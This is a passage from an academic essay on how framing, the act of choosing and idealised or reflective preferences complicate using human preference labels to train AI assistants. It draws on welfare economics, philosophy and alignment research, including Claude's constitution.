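P* also requires a developer to know what the same person would choose in different frames, whereas most datasets show each annotator's choice in only one. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, found a way to learn about a population from such data. Their method can be applied to the founder's figures, in which 80 per cent of annotators choose A under one question and 30 per cent under the other. Suppose that the two questions are equivalent wordings, and that separate groups answered them. The method then needs four assumptions:

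- Each annotator's preference between A and B doesn't depend on the wording.
- The developer assigns annotators to wordings at random, or in some other way unrelated to how they would choose.
- Anyone who would choose the same response under both wordings prefers that response.
- The first wording never pushes anyone away from A.

On the last assumption, the 30 per cent who choose A under the second wording would also choose it under the first, which favours A. The 20 per cent who choose B under the first wording would also choose it under the second. The remaining 50 per cent choose whichever option the wording favours. Among the half who choose consistently, 60 per cent (30 out of 50) prefer A.

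The range is much wider for all the annotators together. The share who prefer A could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if everyone who follows the frame really prefers B, to 80 per cent, if they all really prefer A. The developer therefore can't tell which response most annotators prefer, even with unlimited labels.

The range widens further if some annotators react against the frame. Suppose 20 per cent choose B under the first wording and A under the second. To produce the same totals, 10 per cent must always choose A, 70 per cent must follow the frame, and nobody can always choose B. All the consistent annotators then prefer A, but the share of the whole population that prefers A could be anything from 10 to 100 per cent. Without the assumption that the frame pushes in one direction, Goldin and Reck's formulas give these same limits for the population, and 60 to 100 per cent for the consistent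 annotators.

It would be tempting to apply the 60 per cent to everyone, but people who resist a frame may want different things from people who follow it. Goldin and Reck suggest comparing people with similar characteristics. Suppose half the annotators have run a business and half haven't:

| Annotators | Choose A, first wording | Choose A, second wording | Consistent annotators who prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
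| Have run a business | 90% | 50% | 83% |
| Have not | 70% | 10% | 25% |
| All | 80% | 30% | 60% |

People with business experience are less likely to follow the frame, so they are overrepresented among the consistent annotators. If the followers in each half have the same preferences as the consistent people in that half, about 54 per cent of all annotators prefer A. Another method is to vary how susceptible people are to the frame, for example by having some memorise a ten-digit number before choosing, and to infer the preferences of those affected from the difference in choices.

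Goldin and Reck found this problem in data on pension enrolment. Most employees whose decision didn't depend on the default preferred to enrol, but employees who were more sensitive to the default were even more likely to prefer enrolment. The consistent employees therefore weren't representative of the rest.

The assumption that consistent people choose what they prefer can also fail. Annotators who believe a false claim under both wordings will choose consistently and be wrong both times. And if the frame-followers have no preference at all, as some psychologists would say, there is no preference to infer, and the method cannot tell us anything beyond the 60 per cent.

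### When choosing changes the outcome

Bernheim and Rangel assume that a planner can learn what to give someone by looking at what she would choose for herself. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, show how this assumption can fail if choosing itself brings guilt, pride or anxiety. Their example is a woman who always splits money equally with a friend because she would feel guilty taking it all. She would be delighted if somebody else decided to give her all the money, but none of her own choices can reveal this, because she feels responsible whenever she chooses.

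Formally, she has preferences over pairs (X, x), where X is the set of options and x is the one she picks. Her choices from X show that she prefers her pick to the other options in that set. They don't show how she would feel about receiving the same thing from a different set. If we add the same amount W(X) to the value of every option in X, her choices stay the same, but how she compares options across sets can change completely.

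To measure the effect, Bernheim and colleagues ran an online experiment about dividing money between the participant and another person. In some tasks the participant chose the division, in others a computer chose it, and in a third kind the participant could quietly opt out of choosing. The researchers asked participants what feelings they expected from each option, such as guilt or financial satisfaction, and used their choices to estimate how much weight they gave to each feeling. They then compared the same division when the participant chose it and when the computer did.

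Participants were better off with any given division if the computer chose it without revealing the alternative. The difference was larger for unequal divisions, which suggests that people felt guilty about choosing them. Their choices therefore exaggerated how much they gained from an equal division compared with an unequal one. In some cases, they chose the equal division even though they would rather have received the unequal one. Simply knowing about a more profitable alternative also made participants worse off. Asking people only about happiness or satisfaction wouldn't have solved the problem, because other feelings also helped predict their choices.

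These results depend on people predicting their feelings accurately, and on the weights estimated from their own choices still applying when a computer chooses. The experiment also involved sharing money, which gives people a more obvious reason for guilt than choosing between two pieces of advice. But something similar could happen to the founder. Suppose blunt advice is worth 4 to her however she gets it. Reassurance is worth 5 if the assistant gives it without asking her, but only 2 if she has to choose it over blunt advice, because choosing it makes her feel like a coward. She will choose blunt advice in every frame, so P* will rank it above reassurance, although she would have been better off if the assistant had just reassured her. The developer can't correct this by excluding some of her choices, since she makes all of them under the same sense of responsibility.

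## What the person would prefer under better conditions

If a founder feels like a coward whenever she picks reassurance, none of her choices will show what reassurance is worth to her. All of a person's actual choices may be made under poor conditions, and then sorting through them won't find one to trust. Many philosophers and economists therefore look to what she would choose under better conditions. For preference labels, this gives an idealised label, which is the response a person would pick under stated conditions. A developer can't observe this label and has to infer it from evidence such as her actual labels, what she knew when she gave them and what she says she cares about.

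### Versions of the better conditions

The economist John Harsanyi counted the preferences that a person would have if she "had all the relevant factual information" and was in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a similar test for desires, which a desire passes if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. Philosophers often describe both as accounts of informed preference. Fumagalli, who quotes Harsanyi's formula, calls it "ideal" because it demands so much, and reserves "informed" for preferences that real people can form.

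Peter Railton, another philosopher, made the ideal self an adviser. He imagined a version of the person who knows everything about herself and her circumstances and makes no errors of reasoning. On his account, the person's good depends on what this ideal self would want her actual, less informed self to want.

Preference purification starts from a person's actual choices. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) describe it as treating inconsistent decisions as mistakes and reconstructing the preferences the person would have acted on without those mistakes. In the version they find in Thaler and Sunstein's work, these are the preferences she would act on with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

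In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, which idealises humanity rather than one person. A very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, but only where those extrapolated wishes agree. This would give a label for the founder's two responses only if idealised people agreed on how an assistant should treat founders.

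These versions can produce opposite labels for the same pair. Suppose response A reassures the founder, and its warmth is worth 2 to her. Response B has no warmth, but its figures are worth 5 to someone who doesn't yet know the plan will lose money and nothing to someone who does.

| Who chooses, and for whom | Value of A | Value of B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fully informed founder, for herself | 2 | 0 | A |
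| The fully informed founder, for her actual self | 2 | 5 | B |

The first label is useless as a guide because a founder who already knows everything doesn't need information, so she picks the kinder text. Railton's version avoids this problem by having her choose for someone who still needs the figures.

Two kinds of purification can also give different results. Suppose the founder understands both responses. The comfort A gives her tonight is worth 2 to her, and the benefit of B's criticism is worth 3 but comes next month. If she gives next month half weight, the criticism counts for 1.5 and she picks A. Purification that assumes complete self-control removes the discount and ranks B higher. Purification that corrects only misunderstandings, as Bernheim's does, keeps her choice of A.

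### The argument for idealising

The case for an idealised label rests on five claims:

1. A person's choice is a guide to her good because it expresses what she values in the options.
2. If she misjudges the options, her choice expresses what she values in something other than what she will get.
3. Without the misjudgement, she would choose according to what she values in the actual options.
4. Better conditions change what she knows and how well she reasons, but she remains the same person with the same concerns.
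5. Once her misjudgements are gone, her choice no longer depends on the frame.

If all five hold, the developer gets a single ranking of responses that still belongs to the founder.

The first three claims are hard to deny. Someone who drinks from a poisoned glass wanted water, and the shoppers whom a chatbot misled wanted a television with 8K resolution. Even Infante and colleagues, who reject purification in general, accept it in some cases, such as energy markets where suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs and customers often fail to choose the cheapest. It seems reasonable to say these customers wanted to pay less and made a mistake. But anyone can look up an objective ranking of the tariffs by price, and no such ranking exists for reassurance and bluntness. The serious disputes concern the last two claims, that the idealised chooser is still the same person and that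 frames would no longer affect her.

### The inner rational agent

Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked one group of students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave a second group the mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of those prices. Students in both groups would go home with either a mug or money, but the choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at $7.12. It is hard to argue that getting the mug first is a good reason to value it at more than twice as much. But as Infante and colleagues point out, we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

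Some economists try to calculate what a person would prefer under better conditions. Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They would fit a model with parameters for the patient's biases, such as giving extra weight to losses, and then set those parameters to their "unbiased" values. The doctor would act on the resulting preferences.

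A developer could try the same thing with the founder's annotators, whose labels put A ahead by 1.39 points under one question and B ahead by 0.85 under the other. Treat the two questions as frames. Let g be the purified gap between the scores of A and B, and let b₁ and b₂ be the push that each question gives towards A. In the Bradley-Terry model,

g + b₁ = 1.39
g + b₂ = −0.85

There are three unknowns and two equations. If the first question is neutral, b₁ is 0 and g is 1.39, so A is better. If the second is neutral, g is −0.85 and B is better. If the questions bias the answers equally in opposite directions, g is 0.27. The developer can purify the labels only after deciding which question distorts them, which is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Bleichrodt and his co-authors make the corresponding decision by assuming that expected utility theory is the right standard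 for choices under risk.

Infante and colleagues doubt that a purified preference always exists. They imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is displayed more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows everything about how cake affects his health and how much he would enjoy it. To choose the same food however it was displayed, he would also need a way to weigh health against enjoyment, and they know of no argument that perfect reasoning must supply one. If his reasons leave cake and fruit unranked, he can take whichever is more prominent without violating any principle of sound reasoning.

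If a truly rational person must rank everything, SuperReasoner would have to make up a preference between cake and fruit, perhaps arbitrarily. Nobody could know in advance which he would prefer, and it would be odd to call this a preference that Joe already has.

Infante and colleagues conclude that purification treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The agent supposedly has coherent preferences, which the shell distorts before they become choices. Nobody holds this view explicitly, but economists reason as if it were true when they assume that removing errors would leave a consistent ranking. *'On the Econ within'* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016), a reply to Hausman, adds that psychologists don't need such an agent to explain Joe's choices. A prominent display draws his attention to some features of the food, and he then gives those features more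 weight. Calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to this explanation.

I think this argument refutes the claim that good reasoning *guarantees* preferences unaffected by framing. It doesn't show how often reasoning fails to settle a choice. An annotator who picks a response because she misread a figure or never reached the last paragraph is unlike SuperReasoner.

### Purifying without an inner agent

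Hausman replied that we can sometimes tell what Joe would prefer without believing in any agent inside him. In Hausman's version of the case, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. We can conclude from this alone that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets, so his purified preference is for fruit.

Infante and colleagues answer by adding details about Joe. He thinks that small pleasures matter too, and that people can follow their past resolutions too strictly. He regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but he would have regretted having to eat the fruit if he had arrived at the cafeteria without enough money for cake. They report that a prominent behavioural economist privately suggested asking Joe which context best represents his true self. That may not help, because his idea of his true self could also change between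 the mirror and the cafeteria.

The two sides make different assumptions about Joe. Hausman's conclusion seems safe if Joe regrets eating cake wherever he is, but not if he regrets eating it in some settings and skipping it in others. A developer who wanted to use the founder's regret would therefore have to ask her about it in more than one setting, such as at her desk on Monday and late on Friday night. Hausman also suggests eliciting preferences in an environment without bias, but such an environment is hard to identify. Choosing between two gambles and putting a price on each both look unbiased, yet Lichtenstein and Slovic found that they produce opposite rankings.

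Fumagalli, citing the philosopher Lukas Beck, replies instead that the requirements of accurate information and consistency apply to preferences themselves, whatever mental process produced them. We can therefore check whether a person's preferences are consistent without knowing how her mind works. On this approach, a person's purified preferences are those she would have if her attitudes were consistent but otherwise as close as possible to her present ones.

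This removes the need for an inner agent but brings back the problem of choosing between corrections. Suppose the founder intends to protect her savings and believes she must read the criticism to do so, but still picks A. Her attitudes would be consistent if she picked B, or if she stopped caring about her savings. Each correction changes one attitude, so neither is obviously closer to the founder as she is, and the two support opposite labels.

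We could break the tie by pointing out that losing one's savings is usually bad for people. Someone who treats preferences as evidence of welfare can say this, since she may use other evidence too. This is harder to say for someone who thinks welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because she was supposed to learn what is good for the founder from the preferences alone.

### Informed rather than ideal

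Fumagalli agrees with much of the criticism of ideal preferences and defends a more modest standard, which doesn't require predicting what SuperReasoner would do. A preference can count towards welfare even if the person lacks some information and some of her other preferences conflict. How much she needs to know may depend on who she is and what she is choosing.

Fumagalli also thinks that economists have more evidence than their critics allow. They can work from the part of a person's choices that is transitive, use eye-tracking to see whether she looked at an option, and test her knowledge with tests like Bernheim's. In some experiments, people willingly revised intransitive choices once they noticed the problem. He trusts informed and consistent preferences mainly because satisfying them tends to leave people better off. A person with circular preferences, for instance, might pay a little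 to swap C for B, then B for A, then A for C, and end up where she began with less money.

This is a good reason to want consistency, but it doesn't settle which consistent preference we should attribute to the founder, because she could avoid contradicting herself by always choosing A or by always choosing B. Better information is more useful in practice than consistency, since a developer can correct an annotator's factual mistakes and ask her again without any theory of ideal selves.

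Alternatively, a person's true preferences may depend on context. Abrahamson (2024), in *Permissible preference purification*, argues that economists could accept this and still use true preferences as their standard. To know whether they may correct a choice, they would have to find out what in the person's decision-making made it vary. Suppose the founder prefers A late on Friday because she can do nothing about her plan before Monday, and prefers B on Monday because she is about to sign a lease. Correcting either preference would be a mistake. If she instead picks A on Friday because she is too tired to read B's figures, correction seems permissible. Both cases could produce the same record of clicks, so the developer would need to know why she chose as well as when.

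### Whether one person could judge every life

Idealisers who require full information must also ask whether a fully informed person would still be the founder. Someone deciding whether to keep a business going may need more than a list of facts. She may also need to know what it is like to go bankrupt, and what it is like to give up and take a job. If first-hand experience counts as information, her ideal self must somehow have experienced both outcomes.

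In the 1990s, the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati questioned whether this makes sense. Sobel argued that some experiences depend on not having had others. The founder's hopefulness in her first year may exist only because she has never watched a business fail. Someone who has been through bankruptcy can remember that hope, but she can't feel it as a beginner does. We might imagine that she lives one life, forgets it, lives the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. It is far from clear that she could compare such incompatible lives fairly, or that she would reach the same verdict if the memories came back in a different order. Sobel calls the hope of assessing welfare from such a vantage point "misguided", in a passage that Fumagalli quotes.

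Rosati objects that the fully informed person "may not be someone whose judgments" the actual person would recognise as authoritative. A being who remembers a thousand careers might find one bankruptcy trivial, or all business tedious, and the founder could reasonably ask what that has to do with her. Don Loeb, another critic, extends the doubt to Railton's adviser, arguing that such a counterpart would be so different from the founder that even what the counterpart wished *for* the founder might have no bearing on the founder's good.

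The adviser version solves one problem, as Sobel acknowledges, because it no longer assumes that the informed self and the ordinary self have the same interests. But the adviser must still care about the founder in some particular way. She recommends B if she cares mostly about money, but may recommend A if she cares mostly about peace of mind. Describing her as benevolent doesn't settle how she should balance the two.

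For most preference labels, a less ambitious standard avoids these difficulties. People don't need to live through a bankruptcy to see that a plan's costs exceed its income, and they don't need any special experience to prefer the correct description of a television. Sobel and Rosati's arguments count against full information as a standard much more than against Fumagalli's informed preference. They do matter when an answer could change what a person cares about, as when someone asks an assistant whether to have a child. She can read about parenthood beforehand, but by the time she knows what it is like, her priorities may have changed.

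Sarch notices a different problem. If full information includes the true theory of welfare, the ideal founder would know what is good for her before forming any preference. Her preference would be reliable, but it would not explain what makes something good for her.

### When the order of reflection matters

Even a person with a short list of relevant facts has to think about them in some order. Suppose the founder gives full weight to the first consideration and half weight to the second, because the first has already set her mood. The danger to her savings counts 4 points for B, and her fear of losing heart counts 3 points for A.

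- If she starts with her savings, B leads by 4 − ½ × 3 = 2.5.
- If she starts with losing heart, A leads by 3 − ½ × 4 = 1.

She considers the same facts both times and makes no factual mistake. If we treat the half weight as an error and remove it, B leads by 1. But that assumes that 4 and 3 are her true weights and that thinking about one thing after another only distorts them. If she forms the weights as she thinks, she may have no true weights to recover.

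The statistician Leonard Savage wrote about reflecting on his own inconsistent choices. His axioms for rational choice require a person to choose consistently between the gambles below, which the economist Maurice Allais had put to him in another form. Savage compared Gamble 1 with Gamble 2, and then Gamble 3 with Gamble 4. The prize depends on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
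|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

When Savage first saw these choices, described without the tickets, he preferred Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which his axioms forbid. He then listed what each gamble pays on each ticket. Within each pair, both gambles pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, so he ignored those tickets. On the other 11, choosing between Gambles 1 and 2 is the same as choosing between Gambles 3 and 4. He concluded that he preferred Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 after all.

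Savage seems to have reflected carefully, but preferring Gambles 2 and 4 would have satisfied the axioms equally well. He also started with a theory he wanted to keep, and wrote that holding on to both of his first preferences would be an "intolerable discrepancy". Someone who began by asking how much the certainty of $500,000 is worth, which only Gamble 1 offers, might have kept both preferences and given up the axiom. Some later theories of rational choice permit this. The ticket table helped Savage see a relation between the gambles, but it also framed the choice in a new way.

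An idealiser could respond by counting only the preferences a person would reach whatever the order of reflection. This is a sensible precaution, and it resembles Yudkowsky's restriction to wishes that agree. But it has the same drawback as Bernheim and Rangel's rule for choices, because it cannot rank the founder's pair, where considered answers differ.

### The power to set the conditions

A developer who trains on idealised labels has to specify what the ideal user knows, how long she thinks and what mood she is in. Each of these decisions can reverse a label. The founder would have trouble objecting, because the developer could always reply that she would agree if she were better informed. Unlike an ordinary label, which records something a person did, an idealised label is a prediction about an event that never happens, and for the most demanding versions no observation could show that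 it is wrong.

Infante and colleagues compare this with a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The child's wish is real and reasonable given everything the child understands, so the parent is openly overruling it. If a planner calls an adult's choice a mistake, overruling it looks more like helping the adult get something they already wanted. That description is fair when a customer buys the wrong television, but much less fair when someone simply weighs comfort and money differently from the planner.

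Some conditions set a moral standard rather than one of knowledge or reasoning. Harsanyi wanted to exclude "clearly antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", though a well-informed and consistent person can be malicious. Other philosophers resist this exclusion because what is good for a person and what is morally good are different questions. An assistant may have excellent moral reasons to ignore a user's malice when she asks for help with an angry letter, but those reasons don't show that ignoring it is better for her.

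McQuillin and Sugden say that complete information and unlimited cognition are "inescapably normative" ideas, since someone has to decide what counts as relevant or as good thinking. Fumagalli largely concedes this, but he thinks any judgement about welfare mixes facts with values, so rival theories have the same problem. He seems right, but the concession matters more for a company that trains one assistant for millions of people than for a philosopher defining a concept. The company could reduce its discretion by stating publicly which conditions it assumes and by creating them for real people where possible. It can supply missing facts, as hindsight labels do, but it can't give anyone unlimited cognitive abilities.

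### Stating the values directly

If so much depends on the conditions, a developer might do better not to ask what an idealized founder would prefer. Suppose the developer has decided that this founder would care more about her savings than about one pleasant evening. It could instead write a rule that the assistant should tell people when their plans are likely to lose money. Users can read that rule and argue with it, which they can't do with a hypothetical person's choice.

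In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues mention coherent extrapolated volition and theories of ideal observers, but say it is far from clear how to put such abstract principles into practice. They propose aligning each AI system with the norms appropriate to its role. A system with one narrow task would follow the norms of that task, while a general-purpose assistant would follow the ideal of a good assistant.

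They argue that developers already do this without describing it correctly. An annotator who says which response is more helpful or less harmful is normally judging how well it meets a standard, not reporting what she would want for herself. A model can then learn the standard from her label, and nobody needs to look for a true reward function in her head. This removes the puzzle of why a stranger's preference should measure the founder's welfare.

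In their view, a good assistant wouldn't assume that it knows what the founder wants, or that what she wants in one setting carries over to another. If her options are hard to compare, it would help her choose with good information and stay neutral about which is best. It would respect her values, which may take priority over her immediate request, and let them change without manipulating her. It would also respect other people, and might refuse to help her harm them.

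These norms suggest a response to the founder that differs from both A and B. The assistant could give her the figures, acknowledge that the news is hard, and leave the decision about the business to her. She asked for an opinion on the plan, so withholding the figures would be bad assistance under almost any description of the role. The proposal works well in this case because people largely agree on what an adviser owes someone who asks for advice.

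It does less well when her values conflict. To decide whether her wish for honesty takes priority over tonight's plea for comfort, the assistant has to judge which she would stand by, and that is again a question about idealised preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept informed preferences as a partial solution when people change their minds because they have learned something. But they point out that people also change by practising an art until they appreciate it, or by adapting to oppressive surroundings. In those cases, the later preferences are no better informed than the earlier ones. Under the norms, the assistant should permit acceptable kinds of change, but somebody must still decide which kinds those are.

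The labels can still depend on framing, such as whether the guidelines mention empathy or accuracy first, so the developer has to decide which answer counts.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the norms. For judgements about harm, they suggest that developers could choose annotators from the groups most exposed to it, who also tend to know more about its effects. Copyright holders could have a veto over a model that reproduces their stories, even if most users would enjoy it. These suggestions suit cases in which one identifiable group bears the harm. In the founder's example, the people with most at stake are users, and they disagree about how much reassurance they want.

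Under the proposal, a high reward score would also mean only that a response meets the norms of assistance, and an assistant could meet them perfectly without making the founder better off. Staying neutral about a hard choice may be the right way to treat her, but it doesn't settle which option would be better for her life. Developers who accept this can defend their training as teaching an assistant to behave well, but they can no longer claim that the score measures welfare.

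### Endorsement on reflection in Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) states norms directly and also uses an idealised test. It describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic calls it the final authority on its vision for Claude and aims to make all its other guidance and training consistent with it, but concedes that Claude's behaviour may fall short. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company says it explains its reasons because it thinks this makes training more likely to produce good values.

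Critics have raised some of the difficulties that any set of stated norms faces. The constitution allows Anthropic to add more specific guidelines, for example on where to draw lines in medical or psychological advice. Yuval Shany, in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, finds it unclear which sources these guidelines draw on and which take priority when they conflict. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, object that the constitution leaves its ethical terms undefined, and recommend anchoring them in human rights law. That would give some of the norms a source outside the company, but it wouldn't settle how bluntly to criticise a business plan.

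The constitution applies the idealised test to people's reliance on Claude. Whether that reliance is acceptable depends partly on whether they would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may only want a working program and be happy never to learn how to write one. Someone who is trying to become a programmer might, on reflection, object to the same help. Both could give the help a thumbs-up, so ratings alone would not reveal the second person's objection.

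Endorsement on reflection is a much weaker idealisation than Harsanyi's or Railton's. Ordinary people can reflect, and an assistant can often ask what they are trying to achieve. When applied to a person's reliance on an assistant, the test also limits a pattern of help without requiring a ranking of every pair of responses. But "on reflection" doesn't specify what the person reflects on first. When the founder thinks about how lonely her work is, she may endorse her evening habit of asking for reassurance, but she may reject it when she looks at her bank balance.

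## Asking people to settle their own conflicting answers

If the founder endorses her evening requests for reassurance in one mood and rejects them in another, a developer could show her both answers and ask what she makes of them. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that she should settle the matter herself, because her authority over what makes her better off rests on her ability to compare the judgements she makes in different contexts.

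### The view from manywhere

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev describe a diner who enjoys a restaurant's tasty but oversized desserts at lunch and feels sleepy at work afterwards. Whether he orders one depends on his mood, his colleagues and the display. Under Sugden's "view from somewhere", the choice he makes at the table stands. Under the "view from nowhere", an economist works out what an enlightened version of him would order. His choice at the table is a poor authority if, on reflection, he dislikes how the display affects him, and so is the economist's answer if he values spontaneity. The "view from manywhere" leaves the decision to the diner, who lives through all these contexts, as long as he can imagine the choice from more than one of them.

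The diner's lunchtime and afternoon selves have claims on each other. The afternoon self can object that dessert ruins his work, and the lunchtime self can object to giving up a pleasure for someone who won't miss it. If the diner weighs both claims before ordering, neither self can fairly complain later. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call this a contract between selves but don't specify its terms, so a diner who can't rank pleasure against work is free to decide but gets little help in doing so.

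They define context-dependence using three sets of properties: those that influence a person's choice (M), those he knows about (K), and those that make an option better or worse for him (R). Suppose the restaurant puts a sugar-free cake at the front of the buffet because customers tend to take what is in front.

| Property of the cake | Influences his choice (M) | He knows about it (K) | Relevant to him (R) |
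|---|---|---|---|
| Medium size | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No sugar | No | No | Yes |
| Place at the front | Yes | No | No |
| Blue plate | No | Yes | No |

A context property influences the choice (so it is in M) but isn't relevant to it (so it is not in R). The only context property here is the cake's position at the front. A person's preferences are context-dependent if there is at least one such property.

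Somebody still has to say what is relevant, and Lecouteux and Mitrouchev admit that R is only the theorist's picture of the problem. Their criterion of self-determination therefore leaves R out. It ranks one situation above another if

M \ K ⊂ M′ \ K′

where M \ K is the set of influences the person doesn't know about. The better situation has fewer of these, and all of them are also present in the worse one. Telling the diner that position affects what people take removes it from the set. He may still take the cake, or even decide to let the display settle the matter, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider a perfectly acceptable way to choose.

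This criterion ranks states of awareness, so it can't be used to judge whether response A is better for the founder than response B. Like Sugden's opportunity criterion, it compares two sets only if one contains the other. If a developer has time to warn her about either wording or order, but not both, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev suggest choosing the one that affects behaviour more. They also say that smoking or overeating while aware of the reasons and at ease with them is preferable to living more healthily without knowing why. That is plausible as a claim about autonomy, but hard to believe as a claim about how well the smoker's life goes.

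The first of their two justifications extends Sugden's argument for opportunity to how people form preferences. Freedom to act on any preference you might have is worth less if you can't conceive of having a different one. For example, a founder who has only used a flattering assistant may be free to ask for criticism but never have considered whether she would value it.

The second draws on Amartya Sen's theory of justice. Sen calls a judgement a positional view if it depends on a position the person can describe to others. Someone's opinion of a universal basic income, for example, may depend on whether she is poor or has a health condition that limits her work. Citizens can compare such views in public debate without an expert deciding the result. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev apply the same idea to one person's conflicting views. The analogy is imperfect, because poor citizens can speak for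 themselves, whereas on Monday the founder can only imagine what she will want on Friday. A record of what she said last Friday would help.

Such a record also separates this approach from hypothetical idealisation. The founder herself answers and the developer can check what she said, so nobody has to predict what a perfectly informed founder would say. The real founder may also keep both answers, while idealised labelling requires choosing one response.

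### What people do when they see the conflict

In 1974, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people explicit arguments for the independence axiom, the rule that Savage used to correct his own choices among lottery tickets, but people went on violating it. *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that two large recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse found the same. Explaining the inconsistency does not reliably remove it, at least for this rule.

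In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first asked 110 participants, mostly students, which rules they wanted their choices to obey. One rule says that if you pick gamble P from P, Q and R, you should also pick P when only P and Q are available. If participants adopted a rule, it could be used to make a choice that determined their pay. They adopted the six standard rules about 85 per cent of the time. They adopted reversed versions of those rules, such as picking Q over P once R is removed, about 10 per cent of the time.

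Participants then chose among gambles that earlier research had found likely to produce violations. Whenever someone broke a rule she had adopted, a screen showed the rule beside her choices. She could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was.

| Response to the conflict | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
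| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict in place | 37% | 33% |
| Made some other change | 3% | 11% |

If people had just followed whatever rule they saw on the screen, the two columns would look alike. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards.

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data rule by rule and found that people were reliably more willing to revise towards the standard rule than towards its reverse for only two of the six rules: transitivity and the rule about P, Q and R. They then tested the rule about P, Q and R on 451 people online. Those who had adopted and broken the rule brought an average of 21 per cent of their violations into line with it, compared with 7 per cent for the reversed rule. The difference was statistically clear, but 21 per cent was far below the 71 per cent in the original laboratory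 data. About half of the online participants had also adopted the reversed rule, which suggests that many of them weren't reading closely.

One of the six rules is that someone who picks P over Q should always do so, which closely resembles a repeated preference label. Participants changed their choices to fit this rule in 79 per cent of 52 conflicts and left 13 per cent unresolved. Only seven conflicts were with the reverse rule, too few for a useful comparison. Even a firm result would show only that people want to be consistent, not which of their two choices they thought was wrong.

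Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used choices closer to real life. They asked 596 Cornell students about hypothetical retirement investments, showed them where their answers conflicted, and let them reconsider. On average, the reconsidered choices were more consistent with almost all of the axioms tested. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, who see this design as a direct application of their view, note that the researchers also asked people why they had changed their answers. Possible answers included that they had made a mistake at first, and that all the questions had changed what they wanted. A developer should treat these differently, because a mistake is a reason to discard the old label, whereas a changed preference suggests that the old label was accurate when the person gave it.

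### Reflecting with an AI

An AI could help people reflect before they settle on an answer. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that does this. A participant comments on a few examples of an AI agent's behaviour. A language model guesses which features she is relying on, suggests others, and asks whether they matter to her. She can revise her earlier comments. The system then asks about the example it is least sure of. A language model then serves as her personal reward model by reading the whole conversation and judging new behaviour on her behalf.

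In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent was behaving respectfully as it gathered apples on a small grid, some of them from other agents' orchards. In the second, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should put at risk in a crash. The comparison system used the participants' comments without the reflective dialogue. The researchers also trained small neural networks on 30 ordinary labels from each person.

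| Accuracy in predicting a participant's labels | Respectful behaviour | Crash dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| With reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Without it | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on that person's labels | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on everyone's labels | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved accuracy over the comparison system in both studies, although the second was very small and its result borderline (p = .05). But participants gave the test labels after the dialogue, which may have helped the system understand what they already valued or given them criteria that they then applied. Interviews suggest that the dialogue partly shaped their criteria, since several participants reconsidered what respect meant after seeing the system's suggestions. A person can form a good preference while reflecting, but the extra accuracy doesn't show that the system uncovered a preference people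 had all along. Blair and colleagues also didn't show participants their own conflicting labels or test whether anyone ended up better off.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, propose a larger role for AI as a "thought partner" that explains options, supplies predictions and points out common errors of reasoning. They model this on a savings programme in which workers could discuss their plans with an adviser. Of 315 employees, 286 were interested. A single default would have treated everyone who met the adviser alike, but 28 per cent of them raised their savings at once, 56 per cent chose to start at their next pay rise, and 16 per cent chose no increase.

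The partner's goal is reflective equilibrium, a term the authors take from the philosopher John Rawls. They use it for the choice a person would make after carefully considering all the information available at the time. If D is her actual choice and D* is that considered choice, her error is

ε = D − D*

A worker who saves 3 per cent of her pay but would save 8 per cent on reflection has an error of −5 percentage points. The partner should bring each person's error close to zero, without assuming that everyone errs in the same direction.

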